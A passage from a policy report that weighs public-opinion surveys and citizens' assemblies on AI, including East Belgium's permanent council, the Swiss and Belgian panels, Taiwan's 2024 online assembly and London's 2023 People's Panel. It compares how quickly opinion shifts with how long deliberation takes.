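The Collective Intelligence Project's *Global Dialogues* do this with some discussion. The nonprofit recruits about 1,000 people for each round through Prolific, a company that finds research participants. They spend 15 to 60 minutes discussing AI on the online platform Remesh. In 2025 the nonprofit held a round roughly every two months, with people from 50 to 70 countries. It planned to repeat a core set of questions and change the rest. Its *Frontier AI Agents with collective input*, for instance, describes a round on how far people would trust AI agents to act for them.

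The Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* reports that the share of people who agreed AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their government representatives rose slightly from round to round in three surveys between March and August 2025. The project's *People are relying on AI for emotional support* puts agreement at about 38% over three rounds in that period, so this was a minority view throughout. In samples of 1,000, chance alone can move such a figure by three or four points between rounds, so the slight rise may mean nothing. Over the same five months, AI models' time horizons would have a little more than doubled at the rate METR estimated for models since 2023.

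One of the organisation's own summaries makes opinion look much less steady. *Democracy and AI*, the Collective Intelligence Project's review of 2025, states that 58% thought AI could make better decisions than their local elected representatives. But in the organisation's *How the World Lives with AI*, 58% is the share who trust chatbots more than elected representatives, and only 37% thought AI could make better decisions for them. The review probably attached the trust figure to the question about decisions. A reader comparing the two summaries could mistake this error for a 21-point change in opinion.

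In each of three rounds, people also trusted chatbots to act in their interests but did not trust AI companies to do what is right. Across 2025, 55% trusted chatbots and about 34% trusted AI companies. This suggests that people can like a product and still not want its maker to write the rules for AI.

There is less evidence on what the public thinks AI must never do. In the Collective Intelligence Project's review of 2025, 28% would let an AI system set aside existing rules, or overrule the people in charge, if its own calculations favoured a different course. Most people did not agree, but a single figure is not enough to tell whether that majority will last. Opinion can also vary widely by region. When the organisers asked about AI's effect on personal relationships, agreement ranged from 13% in Central Asia to 88% in Central America.

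The samples also differ from the world's population. *The Global Representativeness Index* (Hadfield and Konya, 2026) measures this difference. Hadfield works for the organisation that runs the dialogues. The index compares each group's share of a sample with its share of the population, where a group might be Indian women in a given age range. A score of 1 is a perfect match. On country, gender and age combined, the seven rounds averaged 0.34, so about two thirds of the sample would have to be replaced with people from other groups to match the world. Even an ideal sample of 1,000 people would score about 0.79, because there are too many groups to represent each one in proportion.

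The representativeness score stayed between 0.33 and 0.36 in every round. Because each round was unrepresentative to a similar degree, comparing rounds is safer than making claims about what "the world" thinks. But the organisers planned to start following the same individuals only in 2026, so the 2025 rounds could not show whether many people had changed their minds in opposite directions while the average stayed level.

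### Surveys that repeat the same questions

Ordinary surveys cover a longer period. In March and April, the polling company Ipsos (2026) questioned 23,532 adults in 32 countries for the fifth year of a survey that repeats many of its questions. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from a Stanford University institute that studies AI, collects the earlier international averages. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports a separate US survey series that began in 2023. The last two rows of the table come from Gallup and the others from Ipsos.

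| Kind of answer | Statement people agreed with | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | Products that use AI should have to disclose it (international average) | – | – | – | 79% | 80% |
| Trust | Companies that use AI will protect my data (international average) | – | 50% | 47% | 48% | 47% |
| Feeling | AI products make me nervous (international average) | 39% | 52% | 50% | 52% | 50% |
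| Feeling | AI products make me nervous (United States) | – | 63% | 64% | 64% | 64% |
| Overall verdict | AI products have more benefits than drawbacks (international average) | 52% | 54% | 55% | 59% | 55% |
| Overall verdict | The same (United States) | – | 37% | 39% | 42% | 38% |
| Overall verdict | The same (Germany) | – | 42% | 47% | 49% | 37% |
| Overall verdict | AI does more harm than good (United States) | – | 40% | – | 31% | 39% |
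| Forecast | AI will reduce the number of US jobs within ten years (United States) | – | 75% | 75% | 73% | 79% |

Nervousness about AI jumped by 13 points between the 2022 and 2023 Ipsos surveys, a period that included ChatGPT's release, and has barely moved since. In the three years after that jump, AI time horizons would have grown about 300-fold at the rate METR estimates for models since 2023. Ipsos concludes that opinions are changing more slowly than the technology, and its figures on nervousness and trust support that.

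Opinions on whether AI does more good than harm have been much less steady. In Germany, the share who saw more benefits than drawbacks rose for two years and then fell by 12 points in one year. In both American series, opinion of AI improved until 2025 and then lost most of that gain. The two series used different questions and samples, so wording is unlikely to explain the shared pattern. The single-country rows are more reliable here than the international average, because the countries in that average have changed over the years.

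Trust in companies is low, but it changes. In the American series, the share who trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly fell from 31% in 2025 to 27% in 2026, still above the levels of 2023 and 2024. Young adults' views changed far more than those of the country as a whole. Among Americans aged 18 to 29, the share who think AI does more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026. These young adults will live with the consequences of AI for longest, and an assembly's 2024 report of their views would have been badly out of date two years later.

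Gallup asked in 2023 and 2026 whether AI does certain tasks better or worse than people. The share who said "worse" fell by seven points for driving, six for financial advice and five for medical advice, and hardly changed for hiring recommendations. Most of those who changed their minds now rate AI as about equal to people. These shifts are small given how much the technology changed in those three years.

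Some of these steady answers may last only because people have not noticed how AI has changed. Stanford HAI reports a forecasting survey in which experts expected generative AI to assist with 80% of American working hours by 2030, while the public expected 10%. Someone who accepts AI in hospitals on the assumption that it will remain a minor tool might answer differently after hearing a week of evidence. Stable survey results can therefore rest on an outdated premise, and they do not prove that informed people would have kept the same view. Defenders of assemblies can fairly use this as an argument for deliberation, since members would at least hear what AI can now do.

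### Two panels 19 months apart

Comparing groups that deliberated at different dates partly avoids this problem. In November 2025, 19 months after the Belgian panel of 2024 finished, 40 people in French-speaking Switzerland met for four days over two weekends. The AI centre at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, organised the meetings with the University of Geneva. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) calls the group an assembly, though it met for about as long as the OECD's average for citizens' juries. The group's final report appeared in February 2026.

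The organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly chosen residents. Of these, 734 completed a survey on AI and 177 offered to attend. The members were drawn from the volunteers by weighted lottery. On the second day the members sorted their concerns into eight groups. They then narrowed these to five and wrote 20 proposals.

| Concern | Belgium, April 2024 | French-speaking Switzerland, November 2025 | Change |
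|---|---|---|---|
| Human control | People should make the final decision in medicine | Limit AI's power to make decisions on its own | Recurs, in broader form |
| Jobs | AI should help people without replacing them | Retraining, changes to unemployment insurance, and a tax or levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses | Recurs, with more specific measures |
| Telling human work from AI | Label AI-generated images | Label work made by people | Same aim, opposite method |
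| Public oversight | The EU should be able to force companies to withdraw AI systems | A federal AI office and an independent audit body | Recurs, at national level |
| Slow politics | The EU should decide faster | Authorities should act without delay | Recurs |
| Environment | A whole message, with fines for wasteful applications | One of several subjects for public education | Less prominent |
| Economic power | AI monopolies are unsustainable | No proposal on monopolies | Absent |
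| Emotional dependence | Not among the seven demands checked earlier | Protect young people from dependency, keep human friends and fund clubs and the arts | Apparently new |
| Cybercrime | Not among the seven demands checked earlier | A federal task force | Apparently new |

The proposals on labels show how an aim can outlast the method. In 2024 the Belgian members wanted AI images to be marked, while the Swiss members wanted a certificate of human origin with a tamper-proof digital signature. The Swiss approach may be more practical once AI-made material is common, because honest creators have a reason to apply for a certificate, while fraudsters have every reason to avoid labelling their work as AI-made. If the Belgian government had made the marking of AI images a permanent rule, it might already need to revise it, though people still want to know what they are looking at.

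The concern about dependence probably reflects changes in how people use AI. In the Global Dialogues of 2025, 67% of participants used it for emotional support at least once a month. The Swiss members also urged people not to humanise AI, advice that would have seemed out of place in a report about image generators. An earlier panel could not have foreseen this issue, however carefully it tried to choose lasting questions.

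### How much the agreement proves

Agreement between panels is weaker evidence if similar experts briefed both. Marcel Salathé, who co-directs the EPFL centre, introduced the Swiss members to AI and spoke again on the second day. The members later proposed lasting public funding for AI research at several institutions, such as EPFL. They rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, but people often don't notice when arguments have been left out.

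Respondents answered the survey before any briefing, so it gives a partial check on whether their concerns came from the experts. Of the 734 respondents, 90% wanted AI systems to tell users they are dealing with a machine, 70% wanted public authorities to control AI development strictly, and 81% were very worried about hacking and other malicious uses. Universities were already the most trusted developers of AI, at 57%, against 10% for technology companies. Most of these concerns therefore did not come from the experts. But only about a tenth of those invited had replied, and the organisers thought the technical subject had put some people off.

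The members themselves raised emotional dependence, which was not one of the six problems the survey listed. They could not have done so if they had only answered fixed questions. Repeated surveys are a good way to check whether an old answer still holds, but a poor way to find new questions.

The briefings also differed, as the Swiss began with a lecture on AI, which the Belgian organisers had avoided. Members of both panels had a large say in the themes, and still arrived at human control, jobs and labelling. But both groups were volunteers in wealthy European countries, and both left with a more favourable view of AI than they had at the start. Neither organiser had a comparison group. Agreement between two small panels makes it more likely that a concern is widespread, but a panel in India or Nigeria might have produced a very different list.

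Surveys reach many more people than dialogues do, but they record quick reactions. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) studied what people wrote when asked for two to five sentences on how an AI model should behave, and treats their replies as "top of mind" preferences that recent news probably influenced. Small differences in questions also matter. Gallup found that the share of Americans who consider themselves knowledgeable about AI rose from 64% to 70% between 2024 and 2026, while the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that the share who felt they knew a great deal or a good amount fell from 47% to 45% in less than a year.

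### Which answers hold, and for how long

The public's firmest answer is that companies should not govern AI by themselves. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey across several countries, finds that people generally prefer public governance to private self-regulation and put safety ahead of innovation. In the Swiss survey, only 6% wanted technology companies to bear the main responsibility. The Belgian and Swiss members, who gave their answers 19 months apart, both asked for stronger public powers.

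People agree much less about which public body should govern AI. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, respondents tended to prefer international collaboration to national authority. The Swiss respondents chose their own government over international organisations by 31% to 7%, and 27% did not know. Trust in a country's own government to regulate AI also ranges from 31% in the United States to 81% in Singapore, according to Stanford HAI. An assembly could settle this question for one country, but there is little reason to expect its answer to hold in other countries, or to last if the public loses trust in the government.

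Public demands for disclosure and human control seem likely to last at least a year or two, and possibly much longer. General nervousness about AI has held steady for three years. But opinion on whether AI is worth having can shift by a tenth of the population within a year, less time than an average assembly takes to prepare and meet. Organisers should therefore ask members what they would require of AI whether it is good or bad overall, and avoid asking which it is.

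None of these series starts before 2022, so they cannot show that an answer will last as long as the 14-day rule. The jump after ChatGPT shows that one product can change public feeling within a year, though feeling may then settle again. A government could watch for the next jump cheaply by repeating a few of an assembly's central questions in a yearly survey and reopening the matter if the result moved by ten points. That rule would have triggered a new discussion once, in 2023, if applied to the international average for nervousness, and this year if applied to Germans' view of AI's benefits.

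## Keeping a panel ready: the permanent citizens' council of East Belgium

A yearly survey can show that public opinion has changed, but people then have to discuss the question again. Once a one-off panel has dissolved, organisers must start over with a new mandate, a new budget and thousands of invitations. Supporters of standing panels think a permanent body would remove this delay. East Belgium has had one since 2019, the first with a permanent link to a parliament that makes laws. Several of its topics have gone from proposal to official response.

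### A permanent council and temporary assemblies

East Belgium is the country's German-speaking region. It has fewer than 80,000 people, according to shortcut's *The Ostbelgien Model* (2022), and a 25-member parliament with powers over matters such as health and education. In spring 2018 the parliament approached G1000, a Belgian organisation that promotes citizens' assemblies, and a group met in Eupen that July to work on a design, according to newDemocracy's *Eupen Model* (2019). Parliament made the design law in 2019.

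The law divides the work between two bodies. A permanent Citizens' Council chooses topics and convenes a temporary citizens' assembly for each one. The assembly writes recommendations and then dissolves, and the council checks what politicians do with them. According to Chwalisz's *Eight Ways to Institutionalise Deliberative Democracy*, the council has 24 members who serve for 18 months, with a third leaving every six months; an assembly has 25 to 50 people and meets at least three times over three months. Full-time parliamentary staff organise both.

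The council's members are former assembly members, so they already know how the process works. They can choose from topics suggested by two or more council members, a parliamentary group, the government or any citizen. The assembly then writes its own question and chooses its experts, according to *Citizens' Dialogue in East Belgium with impact*, an article on the Bürgerrat website.

Assembly members present their recommendations to the relevant parliamentary committee, which must respond. The committee later tells the members what it intends to implement and discusses its reply with them. Within a year of that discussion, it must hold another public meeting on progress. The committee need not accept any of the recommendations, because under Belgian law only elected representatives can make decisions, as Robert Bosch Stiftung's *Country report Belgium* (2024) explains.

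### How long a topic takes

The assembly on integrating immigrants has the fullest record. Its 28 members met five times in 2023 and made 27 recommendations. The dates come from *You can never do enough for integration*, an account by Mehr Demokratie, a German group that campaigns for more direct democracy.

| Stage | Dates | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a topic | May 2022 to 21 January 2023 | About 8 months |
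| Preparing and recruiting | 21 January to April 2023 | 10 to 14 weeks |
| Learning, discussing and drafting | April to 21 June 2023 | 7 to 12 weeks |
| Waiting for Parliament's response | 21 June to 8 November 2023 | 20 weeks |
| Waiting for the draft report on implementation | 8 November 2023 to 12 February 2025 | 15 months |

Parliament responded about nine and a half months after the topic was chosen. AI time horizons would grow about sixfold in that time at METR's latest doubling rate. The implementation report seems to have come about three months late, after a regional election and a change of government.

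Other topics moved at a similar pace. The assembly on inclusive education first met in March 2021 and heard the committees' response in October. The seventh assembly, on old age, presented its recommendations on 17 December 2025. They were still on the committee's agenda in February 2026, according to the records of the Parliament of the German-speaking Community of Belgium.

East Belgium's permanent council has not removed the delay. It took almost 22 weeks to get from a topic to recommendations, while Belgium's one-off panel on AI went from its first invitations to an approved text in about 15. The comparison slightly favors the one-off panel, because its count starts after officials had decided to hold it. But East Belgium was no faster at preparing. It took at least ten weeks from the choice of topic to the first session, and about half of the one-off bodies in the OECD's data prepared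 in under 12.

The main reason is that only the council is permanent. For the integration topic, staff still had to send 1,000 invitations and wait for replies. They had done this before and had rules to follow, which must have helped, but they could not make people reply sooner.

Having a permanent council saves time before an assembly begins, a stage these dates hardly cover. Nobody in East Belgium has to persuade a government to hold an assembly, find the money or negotiate what will happen to the advice. Elsewhere that can take years, or the assembly may never happen. In *The Ostbelgien Model*, Velghe, Bottin and colleagues (2025) credit the law with securing the process beyond the next election. They doubt that similar bodies in Brussels and Wallonia have this security.

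Learning and discussion take as long as in a one-off assembly, and so does the official response unless the law sets a short deadline. East Belgium's process also has an extra stage, choosing a topic, which took the council about eight months. A government with an urgent question could skip that stage by proposing the topic itself, but the public would then have less control over the agenda.

### Keeping the same members

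A different design would save the recruitment time too. Toronto's planning review panel, which Chwalisz also describes, kept the same 28 to 32 residents for two years. After four days of training, they met for a full day every two months to advise the city's planners. Such a panel could take up a new question within two months and, if one day of discussion was enough, answer it the same day. An average citizens' jury needs about 17 weeks, including preparation.

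This design suits AI less well than town planning, because what members learned in their first four days could badly mislead them by the end of a two-year term. They would need a fresh briefing before almost every meeting, though that is still quicker than recruiting a new panel. Members who think of themselves as trained may also be slower to notice that their knowledge is out of date.

### What evaluators found in East Belgium

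Researchers at UCLouvain in Belgium have followed the model from the start. Niessen, Gebauer and colleagues (2022) watched the sessions on inclusive education for their *Observation report on the second citizens' assembly of the permanent citizens' dialogue*. Attendance fell from 24 people at the first session to 22, then 13, then 14. Nine of the last 14 were over 55. Most absent members cited illness or worry about coronavirus, so the figures may be a poor guide to attendance in ordinary years. The researchers advised postponing any session with fewer than 15 people.

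They also saw the tight timetable limit what members learned. By the end of the third weekend, some members still could not say what the region's Service for Independent Living does, although it was part of their subject. Members had heard from many officials and service managers but from no children with disabilities. Some wanted more witnesses, but there was no time to arrange this. These gaps appeared in an assembly with four sessions, so cutting meetings to speed up a standing body would probably leave more of them.

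The original plan was to hold one to three assemblies a year, but following up several sets of recommendations at once was too much work for the staff. Parliament changed the law to require five assemblies per parliamentary term, or about one a year. Chwalisz argues that permanent bodies are cheaper because organisers do not start from scratch each time. That is plausible for a single assembly, but she gives no figures, and follow-up in East Belgium took a lot of staff time. One assembly a year is also very few for AI, where an election, a new model and a wave of layoffs might each seem to deserve one.

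The Bürgerrat article gives the most favourable figures on influence. Parliament adopted 41 recommendations from the first four assemblies, in full or in modified form. Seven of the 14 recommendations on care had some effect, including one that led to scholarships for student nurses. Twenty proposals on housing led to changes. In March 2024 the government presented a digital strategy that took up several of the citizens' ideas, such as information events for parents and keeping public services open to people who are not online. None of these ideas depends on a particular program or device, so they should stay useful as the technology changes.

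The count of 41 probably overstates the assemblies' effect. Velghe and colleagues report that many early recommendations asked for things that already existed to some degree, and a government can easily adopt a recommendation it has already partly carried out. Others were too vague to turn into law. The organisers responded by encouraging members to explain their reasons more fully, so that lawmakers could use an idea even when its exact wording did not work. An AI panel could easily do the same. If a proposal names a kind of product that has disappeared two years later, an official who knows the reason for the proposal can still apply it to whatever people use instead.

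The council has also done more follow-up than the original law required. Parliament only had to inform the council in writing, but the council's representatives now arrange meetings with ministers and sit in on committees that deal with the recommendations. A one-off panel cannot do this, because nobody has the job of following up after its last weekend. This ability to follow up may be the best argument for a standing body on AI. The virtual worlds panel asked for a review of guidelines every two years, but it no longer existed to insist on one.

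Few people outside parliament seem to notice the dialogue. When the organisers held a public information event in its fifth year, only about three dozen people came, according to BRF, the region's German-language broadcaster. Other governments have been more interested. Aachen, Brussels, Lüneburg and Paris have adapted the model, and Luxembourg's Chamber of Deputies (2026) has studied whether a permanent body would be feasible there.

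### A standing panel on AI in Manchester

East Belgium's council covers every subject in its parliament's remit, while Greater Manchester's People's Panel for AI covers only AI. Manchester Metropolitan University set up the panel in 2022 with a grant from the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. The funded project officially ended in March 2023, but the panel carried on.

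According to Manchester Metropolitan University's *Research summary*, the panel's organisers recruit residents at community roadshows and train them, and they particularly want people from groups that technology projects usually overlook. The members are therefore not a random sample. In 2024 Manchester City Council became the panel's "first adopter", and five roadshows toured northern districts such as Moston and Harpurhey (Kaleem, 2024, *Greater Manchester People's Panel for AI continues to inspire and grow*).

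According to Manchester Metropolitan University's *Greater Manchester People's Panel for AI Terms of Reference* (2023), businesses and researchers pitch an idea, product or service to the panel, whose members discuss its good and bad consequences and give their opinion. The people who run council services now bring their plans too, according to *Putting the humans back in*, McMillan and Fairweather's (2025) summary of a conference talk. It was still active in early 2026, when Manchester City Council discussed the panel's latest sessions in a newsletter.

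A standing panel is probably about as fast as deliberation with ordinary residents gets without going online. A manager who wants to use AI to answer housing enquiries only has to wait for the next session, where trained panel members can comment on the plan itself. Nobody has to forecast what AI will do in two years, and the advice comes while the manager can still change something. Outdated premises also matter less, because the panel can look at the next version when it arrives.

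This speed comes with a narrow task and a weaker claim to speak for the public. People who join at a roadshow may be more curious or more worried than their neighbours. Because members review one service at a time, they also have little chance to ask whether the council should be buying so much AI. The main evidence of the panel's influence comes from the university that helps run it, which says the panel helped the council consider the role of AI in its services.

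### Proposals for a permanent body on AI

Several groups want something similar at national or global level. A University of Edinburgh report recommends that the UK government set up a permanent citizens' assembly on AI and society. The report grew out of a one-day event in spring 2026 with 99 people from government, health, finance, universities and the wider public. The university's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* quotes the event's designer, Oliver Escobar, who thinks AI is changing public services and democracy at a pace that has "outrun meaningful public input". He gives this pace as a reason to make the assembly permanent, but his argument is that the public needs a continuing role, which an assembly can provide even if it answers each question slowly.

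Connected by Data, Tim Davies's campaign group, has worked on the global version. In 2024 it published a report on options for worldwide deliberation on AI, among them citizens' reviews of AI summits, a global assembly, and dialogues spread over many countries. Davies (2026), in *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, gives an example of each form, and their times differ a good deal:

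- A citizens' panel followed Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023 and had its recommendations ready after four days.
- A global assembly on climate and food brought together 100 people, who spent more than 40 hours learning.
- A British dialogue on AI in education heard from more than 1,000 students in six weeks. Teachers ran it in their own classrooms with a shared toolkit, and Davies credits it with changes to the government's standards for generative AI in schools.

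The third form is fast because many small groups work at the same time. Each class still needs an hour or two of discussion, but a thousand students in separate classes need no more time than one class of 30.

Davies and three co-authors built on these examples in a white paper published on 6 July 2026, the opening day of the new UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. They call for a citizens' track beside the dialogue, which brought delegations from 163 countries to Geneva on 6 and 7 July, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. The University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* (2026) describes the proposal's three parts: community assemblies at the bottom, engagement by global institutions at the top, and "docking points" between them. A docking point is a fixed place for public input, such as a slot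 on the main agenda or a chance to comment before officials write the agenda. Davies and the co-authors also published a case book of more than 80 public processes on AI from the past five years.

The track would run on the UN's calendar. Davies suggested that the 2026 dialogue identify questions for the public, that assemblies around the world discuss them, and that the results go to the 2027 dialogue. Between meetings, a standing mechanism would record how public input had affected the discussions and report back to the people who gave it. This schedule ensures that the advice has a next meeting to reach, which advice from one-off panels often lacks. But a question chosen one July would be answered the following year, when AI time horizons would be about ten times as long. A yearly schedule suits a question such as what minimum protection people everywhere should have, but not a decision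 about a particular model.

The organisers have started work without waiting for the UN's agreement. The campaign's website, Citizens' Track on AI, lists Connected by Data as interim secretariat and advertised workshops in September 2026 to design a toolkit for community assemblies. Davies's summary of the white paper, *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, names the 2027 AI summit in Geneva as a key moment. If the toolkit is ready by the end of 2026, local groups will have some months to use it before the summit.

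### Insiders, agendas and advice that politicians ignore

Citizens who serve for a long time may start to think like the officials and companies they deal with. Even members of the one-off Belgian panel came to trust AI more over three weekends. A company would have years to befriend the members of a permanent AI panel.

Defenders point to rotation. East Belgium replaces a third of its council at a time, so experienced members can teach the newcomers, and Paris gives the members of its standing assembly a one-year mandate. Chwalisz adds that choosing members by lot helps them avoid capture by interest groups. A lottery stops a company from picking the members, but the company can still lobby them afterwards. The division of labour in East Belgium looks like better protection, because lobbyists can get to know the council, but it only chooses topics, and the assembly that writes the recommendations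 exists for a few months. Losing experienced members also matters less in AI than in most fields, because so much of what they know is already out of date.

The slower timetable may have weakened this protection. According to Velghe and colleagues, the council replaces a third of its members after each assembly. At about one assembly a year, replacing the whole council would then take three years instead of 18 months.

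Control of the agenda is the harder problem, and East Belgium has moved toward the parliamentary control that critics fear. Under the amended law, at least one topic must come from the Bureau of Parliament, where the political groups set parliamentary business. Members of parliament wanted advice on matters they were about to decide. Velghe and colleagues see the benefit, but warn that researchers should watch how much control Parliament gains. The virtual worlds panel, whose topic officials chose, is a good reason to worry. But a council that ignores the legislative calendar when it picks topics will often give late advice. Splitting the choice, as East Belgium now does, seems a reasonable compromise as long as the citizens still choose most of the topics and the assembly still words its own question.

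Finally, politicians can ignore a permanent body just as they can a temporary one. In 2021 the committees agreed to only some of the recommendations on inclusive education, and some members were sceptical. The duty to respond at least forces politicians to give reasons in public, and the council can ask again a year later. Members of parliament take the procedure seriously enough to argue about its limits. BRF reported that Mechtilde Neuens, a member who had once taken part in the dialogue, said in the debate on integration that not every recommendation can be carried out within the year allowed.

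The UN offers citizens no comparable right to an answer. Its dialogue cannot pass laws, and a docking point gives citizens a hearing without obliging any government or company to reply. A national AI council could have a stronger right to an answer than East Belgium's, with a deadline suited to the pace of AI. Parliament took 20 weeks to respond on integration, longer than either the recruitment or the assembly's own work. A four-week legal deadline would have saved more time than abolishing recruitment.

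## Deliberating within days: Taiwan's 2024 online assembly and London's 2023 People's Panel on AI

A four-week deadline would speed up the official response, and organisers can also shorten the deliberation. In March 2024 Taiwan's digital ministry held a one-afternoon online assembly on AI and false information. Less than four months later, the legislature passed a law against online fraud, and Audrey Tang, then digital minister, credits the assembly with the law. A citizens' panel in London took only four days in November 2023, but no authority had asked for its advice.

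### One afternoon in Taiwan

Fraud was already a political problem. An opposition legislator told Tang in early March 2024 that fraud cases had risen from 29,500 in 2022 to about 38,000 in 2023, according to the Taipei Times (2024). Tang thought generative AI might explain the rise because it lets one person impersonate more than 100 others.

Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs commissioned National Yang Ming Chiao Tung University to run a deliberative poll, in which a random sample of people answer a survey, discuss the subject and answer the survey again. The main record is the ministry's *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly*. Organisers sent 200,000 text messages to random mobile numbers from 111, a short number the government uses so that people can recognise official messages. They received 1,760 valid replies, fewer than one for every 100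 messages, which was a much lower rate than for the virtual worlds panel or the Belgian panel.

The organisers selected members to match the population by gender, age and region, and placed people who work in digital industries in separate groups. *Deliberative Polling on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity* (Liu, 2024) reports that 447 people attended, and 436 of them stayed throughout and completed both surveys.

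The university's team wrote a briefing manual with an introduction to generative AI and arguments for and against each proposal. Seven scholars advised on it at a meeting on 6 February. On Saturday 23 March the members watched two videos of about four and a half minutes each and split into 44 groups of about ten on a platform built at Stanford University. Software timed the speakers, prompted quiet members to talk and produced a live transcript. Each group then chose two questions for a panel of experts in subjects such as computer science and AI law. Tang says the deliberation lasted five hours, a sixth of Involve's 30-hour minimum for an assembly.

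The software ran the meeting, but the members formed their own opinions. Tang says members had to convince the nine other people at their table before an idea could go further. In another account, Tang says a language model then combined the groups' ideas into a package. The survey results don't depend on that step, because each member answered individually.

### What changed in five hours

| Statement | Agreed before | Agreed after |
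|---|---|---|
| AI has a negative effect on my daily life | 16.1% | 34.9% |
| AI has a positive effect on my daily life | 67.2% | 76.5% |
| Large platforms should bear the main responsibility for accurate information | 88.5% | 85.3% |
| The government should bear the main responsibility | 87.2% | 86.2% |
| AI systems that break information standards should stop operating until they pass a review | 90.4% | 83.5% |
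| Users should label or watermark AI-generated content | 92.2% | 89.7% |
| Platforms should disclose the AI algorithms they use to analyse content and data | 83.1% | 55.6% |

The fall in support for disclosing algorithms is the best sign that members did more than repeat their first reactions. Disclosure is easy to support, yet more than a quarter of members stopped supporting it in one afternoon, presumably because they had heard about its possible drawbacks. Members also became more aware of both the benefits and the harms of AI, and found the subject more complex than they had expected.

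They learned few facts, however. The average member answered 3.5 quiz questions correctly before the discussion and 4.0 afterwards.

The participants also left the first question on the agenda unsettled. Organisers had asked whether to strengthen self-regulation by platforms or supervision by the government. Afterwards, 85.3% wanted platforms to bear the main responsibility and 86.2% wanted the government to bear it, so at least 71% agreed with both. Some of them may have meant that both should do a lot, but the answers would not have helped a minister who had to choose between the two.

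### From the assembly to the law

In Tang's accounts, the law sounds like a direct result of the assembly. In one, Tang says that more than 85% of the members were happy with a bundle of policies, that the rest could live with it, and that the law regulated the advertisements "only two months after" the assembly. The ministry's results give a separate rating for each proposal and record no vote on a bundle, and the dates don't fit Tang's account well either.

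| Date | Step | Distance from the assembly |
|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | The cabinet adopts an anti-fraud strategy, which it updates in May 2023 | 20 months before |
| 7 March 2024 | Tang tells legislators that the economics ministry will hand over authority for large advertising platforms | 16 days before |
| 23 March 2024 | The assembly meets | – |
| 17 April 2024 | The ministry discusses the results with Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI | 25 days after |
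| 9 May 2024 | The cabinet approves the anti-fraud bill | 47 days after |
| 12 July 2024 | The legislature passes it | 111 days after |
| 31 July 2024 | The law takes effect | 130 days after |
| 16 September 2024 | The ministry publishes the criteria for which advertising platforms the law covers | 177 days after |

The cabinet's part of this chronology comes from the Executive Yuan's *Next-generation anti-fraud strategy guidelines, version 1.5* (2024), the vote from Chung (2024), and the last two dates from the Ministry of Digital Affairs (2024). The legislature voted almost 16 weeks after the assembly. The two-month figure roughly fits both the time legislators had the bill and a separate change to the electronic signatures law, which Tang dates to May.

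Both laws were under way before the members met. Two weeks earlier, Tang had urged legislators to pass the signature amendments. *Conversation with Stanford Graduate Students* (2024) records that on 27 March Tang thought all three parties had endorsed them and were competing only over how soon government offices should have to comply. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' fuller transcript of that conversation shows that officials were already defining which advertising platforms the anti-fraud bill would cover. They had deliberately left out Wikipedia and PTT, a Taiwanese discussion forum, because neither sells extra visibility for posts. They are very unlikely to have worked this out in the four days after the assembly.

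Legislators also agreed with one another. A Taipei Times editorial (2024) noted that the fraud laws passed without much debate and took this as a sign of broad consensus. The process was therefore fast mainly because the ministry had already started and the parties agreed.

The short format still helped with timing. The Belgian panel on AI took 57 days from its first weekend to its last. If Taiwan's assembly had taken that long from its actual start date, it would have finished on 19 May, ten days after the cabinet approved the bill. Members could still have influenced the legislature, but not the government's draft.

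It is harder to find anything in the law that came from the assembly. Chin reported in *Cabinet approves bills targeting scams* that the bill compelled social media platforms to remove scam advertisements. Advertisers who used a deepfake of a person also had to disclose it. The ministry links the disclosure rule to the public's wishes, and almost 90% of the members did want labels on AI-generated content. Tang also told the students that members favoured digital signatures for advertisers. But the proposals in the published results concern false information on platforms in general, and none covers how advertisers should prove who they are. The assembly probably gave the ministry useful public backing for rules it already wanted.

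At the meeting with companies on 17 April, Tang asked for three things that members had strongly supported: labels and sources for AI-generated answers, suspension of accounts that persistently deceive, and marks on AI-made content. In the Ministry of Digital Affairs' transcript, *Meeting with international AI companies on information integrity alignment assembly*, the companies mostly describe what they were already doing. Google's representative, for example, explained a labelling tool that YouTube had launched in March. Meta's representative agreed that labels mattered but pointed out that AI-made content is not necessarily harmful.

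The identity rule has held up so far. In May 2024 only political advertisers had to register under their real names, according to the Taipei Times (2024). In September 2026 the Ministry of Digital Affairs was still applying the law's requirement that platforms verify who their advertisers are. Tang had argued that nobody could tell from content alone whether a person was real anymore, and checking the advertiser works however good the fakes become. About 89% of the members also wanted platforms to use new technology to detect AI-made content. Progress in AI could more easily undermine that proposal, because it works only while detectors can keep up with the fakes. In December 2025 legislators changed other parts of the law, increasing penalties and lowering the threshold for high-value fraud from NT$5 million to NT$1 million (about US$32,000), according to the Taipei Times (2025).

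Tang also says that deepfake investment scams fell by more than 94% during 2025 and that people in Taiwan no longer see deepfake advertisements. The ministry was more cautious in September 2026, describing fraudsters who use AI to mass-produce content and keep switching accounts. Meta alone had removed 10.9 million scam advertisements in Taiwan since March 2024. Removals don't show how many advertisements reached people, so the scams may well have fallen sharply, but they have not stopped.

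### Four days in London

Connected by Data, the British campaign group, organised the People's Panel on AI around the AI Safety Summit of November 2023. The Sortition Foundation was to select 12 members at random, according to *Bringing people together on a topic that affects us all* (2023) by HVM, the firm that facilitated the discussions. HVM wrote that members would attend the AI Fringe, a series of public events alongside the summit, give their verdict on AI, and make recommendations to government, industry, civil society and universities.

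Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 4* (2023) describes one of the panel's days, 2 November. The members listened to talks on AI and the future of work, moved to another venue to deliberate, watched a recording of the previous day's plenary session at the summit, and then returned to the British Library. They also heard from a panel of experts. The day was full, but much of it consisted of events that other people had planned for other audiences.

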